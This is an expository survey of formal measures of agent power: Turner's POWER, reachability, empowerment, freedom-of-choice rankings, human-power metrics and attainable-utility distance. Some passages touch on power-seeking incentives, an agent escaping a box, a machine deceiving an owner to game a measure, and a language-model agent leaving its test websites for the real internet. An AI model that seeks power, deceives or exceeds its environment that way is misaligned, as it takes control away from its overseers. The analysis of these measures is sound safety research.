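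An agent can also be limited by how far ahead it can search, which Turner distinguishes from the discount rate. In the five-state environment used earlier for successor features, an agent that can search only one step ahead goes to state 3 for a reward of 1 and misses the reward of 10 in state 4, even if it is very patient. Turner agrees that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for such an agent. It can't see which later state it will want, so it benefits from keeping several within reach.

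In June 2020, Turner gave a talk, *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, under his screen name, TurnTrout. He asked his audience to imagine facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. He argued that average optimal value is probably still high in this position, because some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate anyone who saw it. Whatever the agent's goal, the optimal policy would be to twitch first and then pursue it. In the comments on the transcript, one reader cited epilepsy in support, and another found the claim plausible but perhaps not probable. The safe example supports the same point without any assumption about brains.

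TurnTrout proposed asking how well this particular person could achieve the goals, instead of how well the goals could be achieved in principle. We describe the person as an algorithm that takes a history of observations and a goal, and returns a policy. The person's power is how well these policies do on average across goals. A human-level algorithm wouldn't find the twitches, so someone facing the soldiers has little power.

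### Sub-optimal POWER

Turner's dissertation turns this idea into a definition. It uses a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns a policy, informally the best one that the agent knows about. Sub-optimal POWER replaces the optimal value in the definition of POWER with the value of that policy:

POWER^pol(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V^pol(s, R) − R(s) ]

If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is ordinary POWER.

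His example has 10^(10^10) actions. At the start, half of them lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half the actions lead to terminal state 1 and half to terminal state 2. From the right state, one action leads to terminal state 3, another to terminal state 4, and the rest to terminal state 5. An agent that explores at random soon learns to reach states 1, 2 and 5, but it is extremely unlikely to find the two actions that lead to states 3 and 4.

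With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the values are:

| What the agent knows | Start | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two special actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

For the agent in the middle row, the left state offers two outcomes and the right state only one. The right state has higher ordinary POWER because it offers three outcomes when the agent's limits are ignored. Turner concludes that a bounded agent can gain power by improving its policies or by moving to states where its existing policies do well.

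Sub-optimal POWER evaluates the agent's policies with the true transitions, so it measures what the agent would get rather than what it expects. It can therefore be lower than what an agent with no choice would get. Suppose an agent in the fork mixes up where the two branches lead, so it always takes the path to the state it likes less. With uniform rewards, it expects 2/3 but gets the lower of two draws, which averages 1/3. It would do better in state 2, where it has no choice to get wrong and averages 1/2. Ordinary POWER can never be below 1/2 with these rewards.

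The definition doesn't specify how to choose pol. After the talk, Ben Pace said he had no good sense of which solutions a human could find, and that the same problem arises for artificial agents. TurnTrout suggested giving the algorithm a limited history or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer.

Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Turner on AXRP, questioned whether agents have a goal that we can swap for another. A program that has finished learning to play an Atari game may have a goal in its neural network, but there is no obvious place to insert a new one. Turner accepted this objection for anyone who wants to build the measure into a real system, but defended separating agents from their goals as a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power.

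A more recent proposal applies similar limits to people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) develops an objective for an artificial agent based on the power of the humans around it, combined across people and over time. Its measure of power allows for people's bounded rationality and for social norms, and considers goals people might have without trying to learn their current ones.

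### What the agent expects itself to do

An agent may know how to get something and still expect not to do it. For example, someone who knows the code to a safe but would never rob it can get the prize in one sense. They should still predict a reward of 0. In his notes to *Reframing Impact*, Turner suggests that the attainable utility behind people's feelings is closer to this kind of prediction than to an optimal value. He leaves aside how people form reasonable beliefs about their own future decisions, because nobody knows how to formalise that.

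A reader put numbers on one of his examples, in which a sad person has three options:

| Option | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mope and watch Netflix | 0.90 | 1 |
| Text an ex | 0.06 | −500 |
| Work | 0.04 | 10 |

The reader asked whether losing one of these options would be a big deal. The best option is worth 10, but the person's expected utility is 0.9 − 30 + 0.4 = −28.7. If the phone breaks, so that texting is impossible, and the other two options keep their relative probabilities, the expected utility rises to about 1.4, while the best option is still worth 10. Losing an option can therefore help someone who expects to choose badly, though it can't help an agent that always chooses the best one.

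Turner's notes also identify felt impact with temporal-difference error, a quantity that many reinforcement learning programs use to correct their estimates. If V(s) is the agent's prediction at state s and it then moves to s′, the error is

R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The prediction error is positive when things turn out better than predicted. If the predictions are right for the policy the agent follows, the error averages zero.

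Suppose a person who doesn't know the code thinks there is a 10% chance that a friend will send it before the attempt. If we ignore the delay, the person values the attempt at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.10009. If the message arrives, this value rises by about 0.9. If it doesn't, which is nine times as likely, the value falls by about 0.1. The expected change is zero, although the person will feel either outcome. The code is 4719 throughout, so the optimal value never changes.

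After the talk, Rob Miles asked whether an agent locked in a box already has the power it will have outside if it has thought of a good plan for getting out. TurnTrout called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs doesn't necessarily expect its power to grow, because its present estimate already includes what it plans to do. But if it thinks escape is too hard and somebody then lets it out, it believes it has gained a lot of power.

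### "Can" in philosophy and logic

Philosophers have long discussed whether a person can open a safe without knowing the combination. One answer is to distinguish being able to do something from being able to do it intentionally. The person can make the movements that would open the safe, but if they tried to open it, they would succeed only by luck.

On a traditional analysis of ability, people can do something if they would do it if they tried. For the safe, this analysis gives different answers for different descriptions of the same movements. The person can enter 4719, because they would succeed if they tried, but they can't open the safe, because they would almost certainly fail if they tried. Optimal value corresponds to the first description and belief-relative value to the second, except that belief-relative value includes the 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which the analysis treats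 as inability.

The best-known objection to this analysis concerns people who are unable to try. Someone with a severe phobia might pick up a spider if they tried, but the phobia stops them from trying, so it seems wrong to say that they can. A measure based on what a person would do if given a new goal has the same problem. If we give someone with the phobia the goal of picking up the spider, the result depends on whether the phobia is part of the old goal, which we have replaced, or part of the algorithm, which we have kept. Filan's doubt about separating goals from algorithms therefore applies to people too.

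Logicians who study strategies draw a related distinction. The agent might know that some plan works without knowing which one, or it might know a particular plan that works. The two statements contain the same conditions in a different order:

- For every environment that the agent considers possible, there is a plan that opens the safe.
- There is a plan that opens the safe in every environment that the agent considers possible.

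Logicians call the weaker statement knowledge *de dicto* and the stronger one knowledge *de re*. Someone who doesn't know the code satisfies only the weaker one. Someone who thinks the door may be welded shut satisfies neither, even though 4719 would open it.

Some logics of strategic ability build this into their definition of a strategy, which must specify the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. The rule "enter the correct code" isn't a strategy in this sense, because it requires a different action in each of 10,000 situations that look the same to the agent.

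The order of the conditions matches the order of the maximum and the expectation. If the reward is 1 for opening the safe and 0 otherwise, and the agent gives positive probability to exactly the environments it considers possible, then a belief-relative value of 1 means it knows a plan that is certain to work, and a hindsight value of 1 means it knows that some plan will work. Probabilities also distinguish between agents that don't know a plan that is certain to work. Someone who has narrowed the code down to two equally likely numbers has a belief-relative value of 1/2, while someone with no information has a belief-relative value of 1/10,000.

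### "Could" in a deterministic world

If physics determines everything a person will do, only one course of action is physically possible. The best possible result would then be whatever the person actually gets, so attainable utility would seem to be an empty idea. In *Possibility and Could-ness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) answers this objection by describing how simple planning programs work.

Such a program has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. It labels each state it finds a way to reach "reachable". If it can get from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable. When the goal gets the label, the program has a plan, before it has taken any action.

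Yudkowsky argues that "I could do it" is how it feels from the inside when a program labels a state as reachable. Before it can choose, the program has to work out what would follow from each action and compare the results. Even a deterministic program must do this, since it can't know its choice until the calculation is finished. "Could" therefore means that the agent would reach a state by taking a certain action if it wanted to. A person who has no wish to die could jump off a cliff in this sense, even if it is physically impossible that they will. He distinguishes this from using "could" for anything with some probability of happening, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that I could have one whenever I wanted.

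On this account, whether people feel that they could open the safe depends on whether they have found a sequence of actions that they think would open it. Someone with no idea of the code has found no such sequence. Someone who wrongly believes the code is 2580 has found one and feels able to open the safe, because the feeling depends on the planner's model of the world. The account therefore explains belief-relative ability well, but whether the feeling is correct depends on the true transitions.

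It also leaves open what else changes when the agent supposes that it acts differently. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses an agent that plays a game against an exact copy of itself, in which each can cooperate or defect. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the agent gets 2p on average by cooperating and 2p + 1 by defecting. An agent that follows causal decision theory holds the copy's action fixed, so it defects. But identical copies always do the same thing, so each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

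The paper concludes that causal decision theory leaves out a logical connection between the agent's action and its copy's. This omission affects the agent's attainable utility as well as its choice. If the agent is certain that its copy will cooperate, its attainable utility appears to be 3, which it can never actually get. When the connection is taken into account, the attainable utility is 2. A Markov decision process avoids the problem because its transition function already specifies what follows from every action, including actions the agent will never take. If the environment contains copies or predictions of the agent, someone has to decide what that function should specify.

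### Choosing which value to use

Suppose a machine secretly changes the code on someone's safe, where opening the safe is worth 1 and failing to open it is worth 0. The optimal value is still 1, because some code still opens the safe. The owner also still expects 1, because they don't know the code has changed. But the value their plan would actually achieve has fallen from 1 to 0. To tell whether the machine has made the owner worse off, we therefore have to look at what the owner would actually achieve with the knowledge they have.

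If we judged the machine by the owner's expectation, it could also improve its score by deception. After telling the owner that the code had changed, it could give them a false code and insist that it was correct. The owner's expectation would fall and then recover, but they still couldn't open the safe. The owner's expectation is the right quantity for explaining how they feel or predicting whether they will look for the new code.

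Optimal value is more useful for an agent whose abilities we don't know, particularly when the value is low. If no sequence of actions leads out of a box, no agent can escape from it, however much it knows or how fast it thinks. This assumes that the model of the box includes every action the agent has. We learn much less from a high optimal value. Every safe with a working code has an optimal value of 1 for a thief at the keypad, so a manufacturer can't use this value to choose between a four-digit lock and an eight-digit one. The manufacturer can instead use the belief-relative value for a thief who knows the design but not the code, which falls from 1 in 10,000 with four digits to 1 in 100 million with eight.

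## Reachability, empowerment and freedom of choice

Attainable utility measures what a situation allows by how well an agent can achieve different goals. Researchers in robotics, artificial life and economics have instead measured which states the agent can reach, how much its actions affect what it later observes, or how many options it has. Most of these measures, like POWER, rank state 1 of the three-state fork above state 2. The rankings start to differ when outcomes are uncertain, when choices come in sequence and when some options are nearly the same.

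### Reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x, y) = max over π of E[ γᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. A run that never arrives contributes 0. At γ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving. At γ = 1/2, states 2 and 3 of the fork each have a reachability of 1/2 from state 1, and every state has a reachability of 1 from itself.

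Reachability is closely related to attainable utility for a goal that rewards only y. An agent with this goal earns nothing before it arrives, and from then on it can get the optimal value at y. If I_y is the reward function that gives 1 at y and 0 elsewhere, then

V∗(x, I_y) = Reach(x, y) × V∗(y, I_y)

For state 2 of the fork, this gives 1/2 × 2 = 1 at state 1. The two quantities are equal if the agent can be in y only once. Otherwise a change in the environment can affect them differently, because reachability depends only on the first arrival. If state 2 led back to state 1 instead of to itself, the attainable utility of this goal at state 1 would fall from 1 to 2/3, but the reachability of state 2 would still be 1/2.

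To compare two situations, one could ask only how easily the agent can get back from the new one to the old one. But this gives the same answer for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since both are irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore average the losses over all states. The relative reachability measure of state s, compared with a baseline state b, is

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × sum over x of max( Reach(b, x) − Reach(s, x), 0 )

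If state 1 of the fork is the baseline and the agent moves from it to state 2, the reachability of state 1 falls from 1 to 0 and that of state 3 from 1/2 to 0. State 2 becomes easier to reach, but the formula ignores gains. The measure is therefore (1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. At γ = 1 it is 2/3, because the agent can no longer reach two of the three states.

Relative reachability detects some changes that POWER misses. States 2 and 3 of the fork have the same POWER, but an agent in state 3 can't reach state 2, so the measure for state 3 is 1/3 when state 2 is the baseline. The measure takes the difference for each state before averaging, so gains don't cancel losses. This is useful for penalizing side effects, which is what Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to do.

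However, measuring the reachability of each state separately doesn't cover every goal. In the earlier example with two even gambles, one between absorbing states 2 and 3 and the other between 3 and 4, adding a gamble between 2 and 4 leaves the reachability of every state unchanged. With uniform rewards, it raises POWER from 0.583 to 0.625, because the agent can now always choose the gamble between the two best states. Krakovna and colleagues also mention that reachability ignores any penalties the agent incurs on the way to a state, and that the plain average gives every state equal weight, although people care much more about some states than others.

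### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent can affect what it will later sense. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a measure that would apply to any organism or robot without a task-specific utility function. They were inspired in part by the board game Othello, where having more available moves is generally an advantage. But counting moves isn't enough, because different moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results.

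They treat the agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the received signal. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the reading can carry about the actions:

Empowerment over n steps = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. The mutual information I(A; S) is

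I(A; S) = sum over a and s of p(a) p(s|a) log₂[ p(s|a) / p(s) ]

where p(s|a) is the probability of reading s after sequence a, and p(s) is its overall probability. The result is in bits.

The mutual information also equals H(S) − H(S|A), the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. In a deterministic world the actions determine the reading, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the greatest possible value of H(S). H(S) is greatest when the agent makes every possible reading equally likely, so an agent that can produce k different readings after n steps has empowerment log₂ k. When the sensors show the full state, k is the number of distinct states the agent can be in after exactly n steps.

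At state 1 of the fork, k is 2 and empowerment is 1 bit for every n. At state 2, empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even if the agent has many actions, because all of them keep it there. POWER with uniform rewards is 2/3 at state 1 and 1/2 at state 2, so both measures are higher at state 1.

Empowerment and POWER respond differently to noise. If each path from state 1 leads to the wrong branch one time in five, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.278, a loss of 72%. POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.600, so its advantage over the no-choice value of 0.5 shrinks by only 40%. An agent that usually gets the state it wants can still earn much of the reward, even though the outcome is now a poor indicator of what it chose.

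#### What the agent can sense

Klyubin and colleagues use the agent's own sensors because an outside observer might see effects that the agent can't. A neurosurgeon may notice that a person can make a particular neuron fire, but the person may never perceive the firing. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as measuring both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

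Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. If the agent in the fork can't tell states 2 and 3 apart, its empowerment at state 1 is 0 bits, while POWER is still 2/3 because the rewards depend on the states themselves. Conversely, an agent in a dark cave gains empowerment if it can produce a flash it can see, even if the flash is useless to it.

The formula also assumes that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance. Suppose the agent is first put at random in one of two equally likely rooms. In the first room, "left" leads to absorbing state A and "right" to absorbing state B, and in the second room the two are swapped. Two-step empowerment is 0 bits, because neither sequence makes A more likely than the other. But an agent that sees which room it is in can always reach whichever state it prefers. POWER includes this ability, and at γ = 1/2 it is 0.583, above the 0.5 of an agent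 with no choice. Klyubin and colleagues recognise that knowing more about the environment's state can raise empowerment, but their basic formula doesn't include this effect.

### Turner's objections to empowerment

Turner's dissertation argues that POWER is better suited than empowerment to Markov decision processes, partly because empowerment requires someone to choose the horizon n. That choice can change which state ranks higher, as the early and late states from the discussion of discounting show. In the early state the agent chooses its next state but not its final one, and in the late state it chooses its final state but not its next one. One-step empowerment is therefore 1 bit in the early state and 0 in the late state, while two-step empowerment is 0 in the early state and 1 bit in the late state. POWER combines all future steps, but its ranking of these two states still reverses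 at γ = 1/2, so it avoids an arbitrary choice only if the agent already has a discount rate.

He also gives a case where empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it doesn't converge as n grows. This happens, for instance, if an agent can move to either of two states that each lead straight back to the start. After an odd number of steps, the agent can be in either of those states, but after an even number it can only be at the start. Empowerment therefore alternates between 1 bit and 0, while POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

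This is a weak reason to prefer POWER, because the problem comes from looking at a single moment. Averaging the n-step values with weights that shrink by a factor of γ per step gives 1/(1 + γ) bits, which also has a limit.

Turner's remaining case concerns two choices in a row. An agent passes through one of two middle states and finishes in one of two absorbing states. In a "tied" version, each middle state leads to its own final state, while in a "free" version the agent can reach either final state from either middle state. Empowerment is 1 bit in both versions for every n, because the agent has two possible positions after n steps. But only the free version lets it choose the better middle state and the better final state separately. With uniform rewards and γ = 1/2, POWER is 0.617 in the tied version and 0.667 in the free one.

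Standard empowerment does miss something in this case. One remedy, which Klyubin and colleagues allow, is to use the whole sequence of readings instead of only the final one. Empowerment over two steps is then 1 bit in the tied version and 2 bits in the free one. Turner suggests a similar adjustment, using the state trajectories that stationary policies produce.

But counting whole sequences creates a new problem. An agent that can stay in its room or cross to another at every step can produce 2ⁿ sequences in n steps, so its empowerment is n bits, which grows without limit as n increases. Most of those sequences differ only in when the agent crossed. POWER with uniform rewards never exceeds 2/3 in this environment. The cases therefore favour POWER for measuring how well an agent could do at its goals, but they don't count against empowerment as a measure of how much an agent can make happen,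 which doesn't depend on goals.

The measures also differ in how much a further option adds. With a free choice among k absorbing states, empowerment is log₂ k and POWER with uniform rewards is k/(k + 1). Doubling the options always adds 1 bit of empowerment, but it raises POWER by 0.133 when k is 2 and by 0.0005 when k is 1,000. POWER levels off because the uniform distribution has a maximum reward. If we extend Turner's definition to unbounded rewards and draw them from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of the best of k draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which grows roughly in proportion to log k, as empowerment does.

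### Preference for flexibility

Economists developed an idea closely related to POWER decades earlier. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies how people rank menus, which are sets of options from which they will later choose one. If people know what they will want, a menu is worth as much as its best item, so combining two menus is no better than having the better one. Kreps allowed the combined menu to be strictly better, as it can be for a diner who doesn't yet know whether they will want fish or meat.

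His theorem requires that a menu be at least as good as any part of it. It also requires that if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. A person whose rankings meet these conditions behaves as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. In a common form, the value of menu A is

W(A) = sum over k of p_k × max over x in A of u_k(x)

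where u_k is a possible future utility function and p_k is its probability. Nehring (1999) calls the maximisation of such an average the maximisation of expected indirect utility.

If the utility functions are reward functions and the menu consists of absorbing states, this is POWER. Turner chooses the distribution over reward functions, whereas Kreps infers the possible tastes from how a person ranks menus.

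This inference is limited because, as Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, the existing representations can't separate a person's tastes from the probabilities of those tastes. Suppose someone is equally likely to want state 2, with a utility of 2, or state 3, with a utility of 1. The menus {2}, {3} and {2, 3} are then worth 1, 1/2 and 3/2 to them. The menus would have the same values if the probabilities were 2/3 and 1/3 and both utilities were 1.5. This is the scale problem again, since only the product of probability and utility can be inferred from behaviour. Sadowski's solution is to let the ranking of menus depend on information that the person receives before choosing.

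*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) showed that a richer set of choices makes the set of possible future preferences essentially unique. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, such as a dieter who chooses a restaurant that serves no dessert. POWER can't represent this preference because it assumes that the agent will always choose what is best for its goal.

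### Freedom of choice

A menu can also matter to people who already know what they will choose. A voter who is certain to support one party still loses something if all the others are banned. For judgements of this kind, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three conditions on a ranking of menus:

1. All menus with one option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
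3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu prove that the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions orders menus by their number of options. By the first condition, {a} and {c} rank equally. By the third, adding b to both keeps them equal, so {a, b} and {b, c} also rank equally. Repeating this step makes all menus of the same size equal, and the second condition then puts larger menus above smaller ones. They call the result naive, although each condition looks plausible by itself.

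Empowerment ranks states the same way as counting options when each option leads with certainty to a different outcome, because empowerment is then log₂ k for k options, which rises with k. In the fork, counting gives 2 options at state 1 and 1 at state 2.

The standard objection is that near-identical options shouldn't count twice. Someone who can take a train or a blue car seems to have more choice than someone who can take a red car or a blue car, though both have two options. The problem comes from the third condition. The train alone and the red car alone offer equal freedom, so adding the blue car to each must leave them equal. But someone who has the train gains a new way of travelling, while someone who has the red car gains only a new colour.

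One response is to group similar options and count the groups, but this requires deciding which options are similar. With POWER, one makes this decision by choosing the distribution over reward functions. Suppose the two cars have the same uniform reward with probability q, and independent uniform rewards otherwise. The menu of two cars is then worth 2/3 − q/6, and the menu of the train and the blue car is worth 2/3. If colour never matters, q is 1 and the second car adds nothing. If all rewards are independent, POWER has the same fault as counting. This is why splitting a state by the position of a pebble raised POWER in the earlier example.

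### Counting the goals a person can achieve

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham combine goals with the logarithmic form of empowerment. A goal g is a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and V(s, g) is the probability that the person achieves it from state s. The person's power is

W(s) = log₂[ sum over g of V(s, g)^ζ ]

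When ζ (zeta) is above 1, reliably achievable outcomes count for more than uncertain ones whose probabilities add up to the same total. Heitzig and Potham compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses that have four possible outcomes in all. At ζ = 1, both choices give 1 bit. At ζ = 2, the value they favour, the certain outcomes still give 1 bit, but the coin tosses give log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

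V comes from a model of how people behave, so it is not an optimal value. In this model, people act partly from habit and otherwise choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best. When they plan, they expect the artificial agent to take the worst action that its commitments permit. Their power depends on what they would actually achieve by acting on these plans. Someone who doesn't know the code to a safe therefore has little power to open it, as is also the case under Turner's sub-optimal POWER. The agent's commitments can also increase people's power directly, since people plan better when they can rule out bad surprises.

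Measuring achievement by probability avoids the scale problem, because no goal can count for more than 1. The choice of goals matters all the more. Heitzig and Potham warn that using single states as goals would behave badly when someone refines the model of the world. The table compares their metric with the others for a fully rational person, using single final states as goals, ζ = 2 and uniform rewards for POWER:

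| Situation | Empowerment (bits) | Heitzig and Potham's metric (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only state 2 available | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| A coin decides between 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.500 |
| Free choice between 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.667 |
| The same, but each path goes wrong one time in five | 0.278 | 0.356 | 0.600 |
| State 3 split in two, the person picks the version | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0.750 |
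| State 3 split in two, a coin picks the version | 1 | 0.585 | 0.646 |

Only Heitzig and Potham's metric distinguishes a guaranteed outcome from a coin toss that the person can't influence. In the last row, empowerment is the same as before the split, because one can still tell from the outcome which path the person took. All three measures rise when the person can pick between trivial versions of state 3. If the two versions count as one goal, Heitzig and Potham's metric stays at 1 bit in the last two rows.

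*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives the formula from seven conditions and replaces the probability of achieving a goal with a discounted probability. The discounted probability is 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise γ times its expected value at the next step. With each state of the fork as a goal and γ = 1/2, power is log₂(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 0.585 bits at state 1 and 0 at state 2. Unlike POWER, the revised metric includes the present state.

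Four of the conditions imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal. They require that the labels of goals don't matter, that achieving any goal more reliably increases power, that goals with equal values in two situations don't affect how those situations rank, and that unreachable goals add nothing. A preference for reliability makes each term a convex function of the chance of success. Requiring that an equal delay to all goals never changes the ranking makes each term that chance raised to a fixed exponent. Requiring that power add up across parts of life that don't interact makes power the logarithm of the sum.

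If every goal is either certain or impossible, the metric is log₂ of the number of achievable goals, so it ranks situations as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. The objection about the cars also applies to the metric, because the formula ignores the goals' labels and so can't account for how similar two goals are. Whoever lists the goals has to deal with similarity beforehand.

Heitzig and Potham prove that their metric is never below empowerment in a one-step choice if ζ = 1, the person is fully rational and each goal is a single final state. In the noisy fork, for example, their metric is 0.678 bits and empowerment is 0.278 bits. Their metric can fall below empowerment for people who choose imperfectly, because empowerment doesn't account for their mistakes.

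In the simplest setting, the 2026 paper combines individual powers W₁, W₂ and so on into a group total of −log₂(2^(−W₁) + 2^(−W₂) + …). Two people with 1 bit each have a total of 0. If one has 10 bits and the other none, the total is about −0.001, so even a huge gain for one person can't make up for the other's loss. Support for the metric is so far mostly theoretical. The paper works through stylised situations and leaves empirical tests to a companion paper.

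### Estimating the empowerment of language-model agents

Empowerment has had more testing on language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions such as clicking a link. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, ask whether it can indicate an agent's general ability without a set of hand-made tasks. They use effective empowerment,

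average over visited states s of I(a; s∗ | s)

where a is the agent's action and s∗ is the state after a random number of further steps, with distant steps less likely. The formula uses the agent's actual behaviour instead of the best distribution over actions. An agent that always goes from state 1 of the fork to state 2 therefore has an effective empowerment of 0, although its empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' sense is 1 bit. To get varied behaviour, Song and colleagues give the agents many different goals, but the calculation itself uses no goals or rewards.

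Mutual information is difficult to calculate from text because many sentences can describe the same state. The EELMA method turns descriptions into lists of numbers and trains two scores for how well a later description fits an earlier one. One score takes the action into account and the other does not, and the average difference between them estimates the mutual information. In small grids and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. With reworded descriptions in the grid, the typical error was 0.30 bits for direct counting and 0.05 bits for EELMA.

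Song and colleagues then compared effective empowerment with task rewards. Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and rewards fell too. They also tested four models, all released by mid-2025, on the simulated websites of the WebArena benchmark. Effective empowerment and reward had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 on three kinds of site, but no clear relationship on the shopping site, where the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices. When all the sites were pooled, the correlation was 0.39.

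The failures show that an agent can have many effects without being capable. One model left the simulated sites for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its estimated empowerment but didn't help with the tasks. On the airline tasks in a customer-service test, larger models had higher empowerment and did better. But on the retail tasks, where success rates were only 3–7%, the smallest models had the highest empowerment because their invalid commands produced many different error messages.

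The measure may be better for identifying important moments. In a version of a shopping site where the agent had to find a password and log in, the estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure also reflects approximation error. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to monitor agents that gain access to restricted systems. They also acknowledge that more options aren't always better, since one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

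Here are the inputs and main weaknesses of each measure:

| Measure | What it needs | What it ignores | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Transitions, a discount rate and a baseline state | Rewards on the way, and goals that combine several states | When some states matter far more than others |
| Empowerment | Transitions, the agent's sensors and a horizon | Whether outcomes are worth having, and reactions to events along the way | When trivial effects are easy to produce, or choices come in sequence |
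| Preference for flexibility | A person's ranking of menus | The split between tastes and their probabilities | When behaviour doesn't reflect what the person will want |
| Counting options | A list of options | Quality, similarity and reliability | When options are nearly the same |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric | Transitions, a list of goals and a model of human behaviour | Similarity between goals, and how much each one matters | When the list contains many versions of one goal |
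| Effective empowerment | Records of an agent's behaviour | Options the agent never uses | When varied errors or irrelevant actions look like control |
| POWER | Transitions, a discount rate and a distribution over reward functions | Which goals gain and which lose, and the limits of real agents | When the distribution is arbitrary, or the agent can't find the best policy |

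## Measuring how an action changes what can be achieved

POWER, reachability and empowerment describe what an agent can do from one state. Comparing POWER before and after an action can miss changes in what the agent can achieve. For example, states 2 and 3 of the three-state fork have equal POWER but suit opposite goals. Turner therefore defines a distance between states that measures how much the agent's prospects change for each goal, then averages over the goals.

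### Attainable utility distance

For a distribution D over reward functions, the attainable utility distance between states s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = E[ |V∗(s, R) − V∗(s′, R)| ], with R drawn from D

The vertical bars turn every change into a positive number, so a gain for one goal can't cancel a loss for another. When the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 of the fork, the optimal values for the three indicator reward functions change as follows:

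| Goal | V∗ at state 1 | V∗ at state 2 | Change | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be in state 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Be in state 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| Be in state 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

If the three goals are equally likely, the average change is −1/3 and the distance is 1. If only states 2 and 3 are possible goals, the average change is 0, but the distance is still 1.

With independent uniform rewards, the distance between states 1 and 2 is 11/24, or about 0.458, while their average optimal values differ by 1/6. States 2 and 3 have the same average optimal value, but the distance between them is 2/3.

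Turner proves that the distance is never smaller than the difference in average optimal value. An action that greatly changes the agent's average optimal value therefore always produces a large distance. The distance equals the difference if one state is at least as good as the other for every goal.

For a continuous distribution, any two different states have a positive distance between them, even if they differ only in a trivial detail. For example, suppose state 1 is split into two states that differ only in the position of a pebble. They have equal POWER, but with independent uniform rewards the distance between them is 1/3, because the distance includes the reward of the present state.

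Reversible moves produce small distances when γ is high. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider two states where the agent can get from either one to the other with certainty in at most k steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that no goal's optimal value differs between the two states by more than

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.996, this limit is 1 for a move the agent can undo in one step and about 9.8 for one that takes ten steps to undo. An irreversible move can change an optimal value by up to 250.

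### Correcting an agent after a mistake

Turner wanted to measure such changes because designers often give an agent the wrong reward function. In his AXRP interview, he described how people give an AI a goal, watch it go wrong and correct it. This can fail if the agent does something irreversible before the correction. For example, if a factory robot breaks an expensive machine, even a better reward function won't let it make that machine's products.

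To measure the damage, Turner compares the value of the agent's policy with the best and worst values that any policy could have had for the correct reward function:

proportional regret = (V∗ − V^π) / (V∗ − V^min)

A policy's regret is 0 if the policy is optimal and 1 if it is the worst one. If the correct reward function could be either R or its negative, no policy can guarantee a regret below 1/2, because any policy's regrets for the two functions add up to 1.

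A better guarantee is possible if designers can correct the agent. If they replace its policy after t steps with the best one for the correct goal, and the agent can then return to its starting state with certainty within k steps, the regret is at most 1 − γ^(t+k) for every reward function. When t + k is 10, this bound is about 0.10 at γ = 0.99 but 0.999 at γ = 1/2. The guarantee doesn't apply to the fork, because the agent can't undo its move. The result also assumes that designers can install any policy, which Turner calls optimistic.

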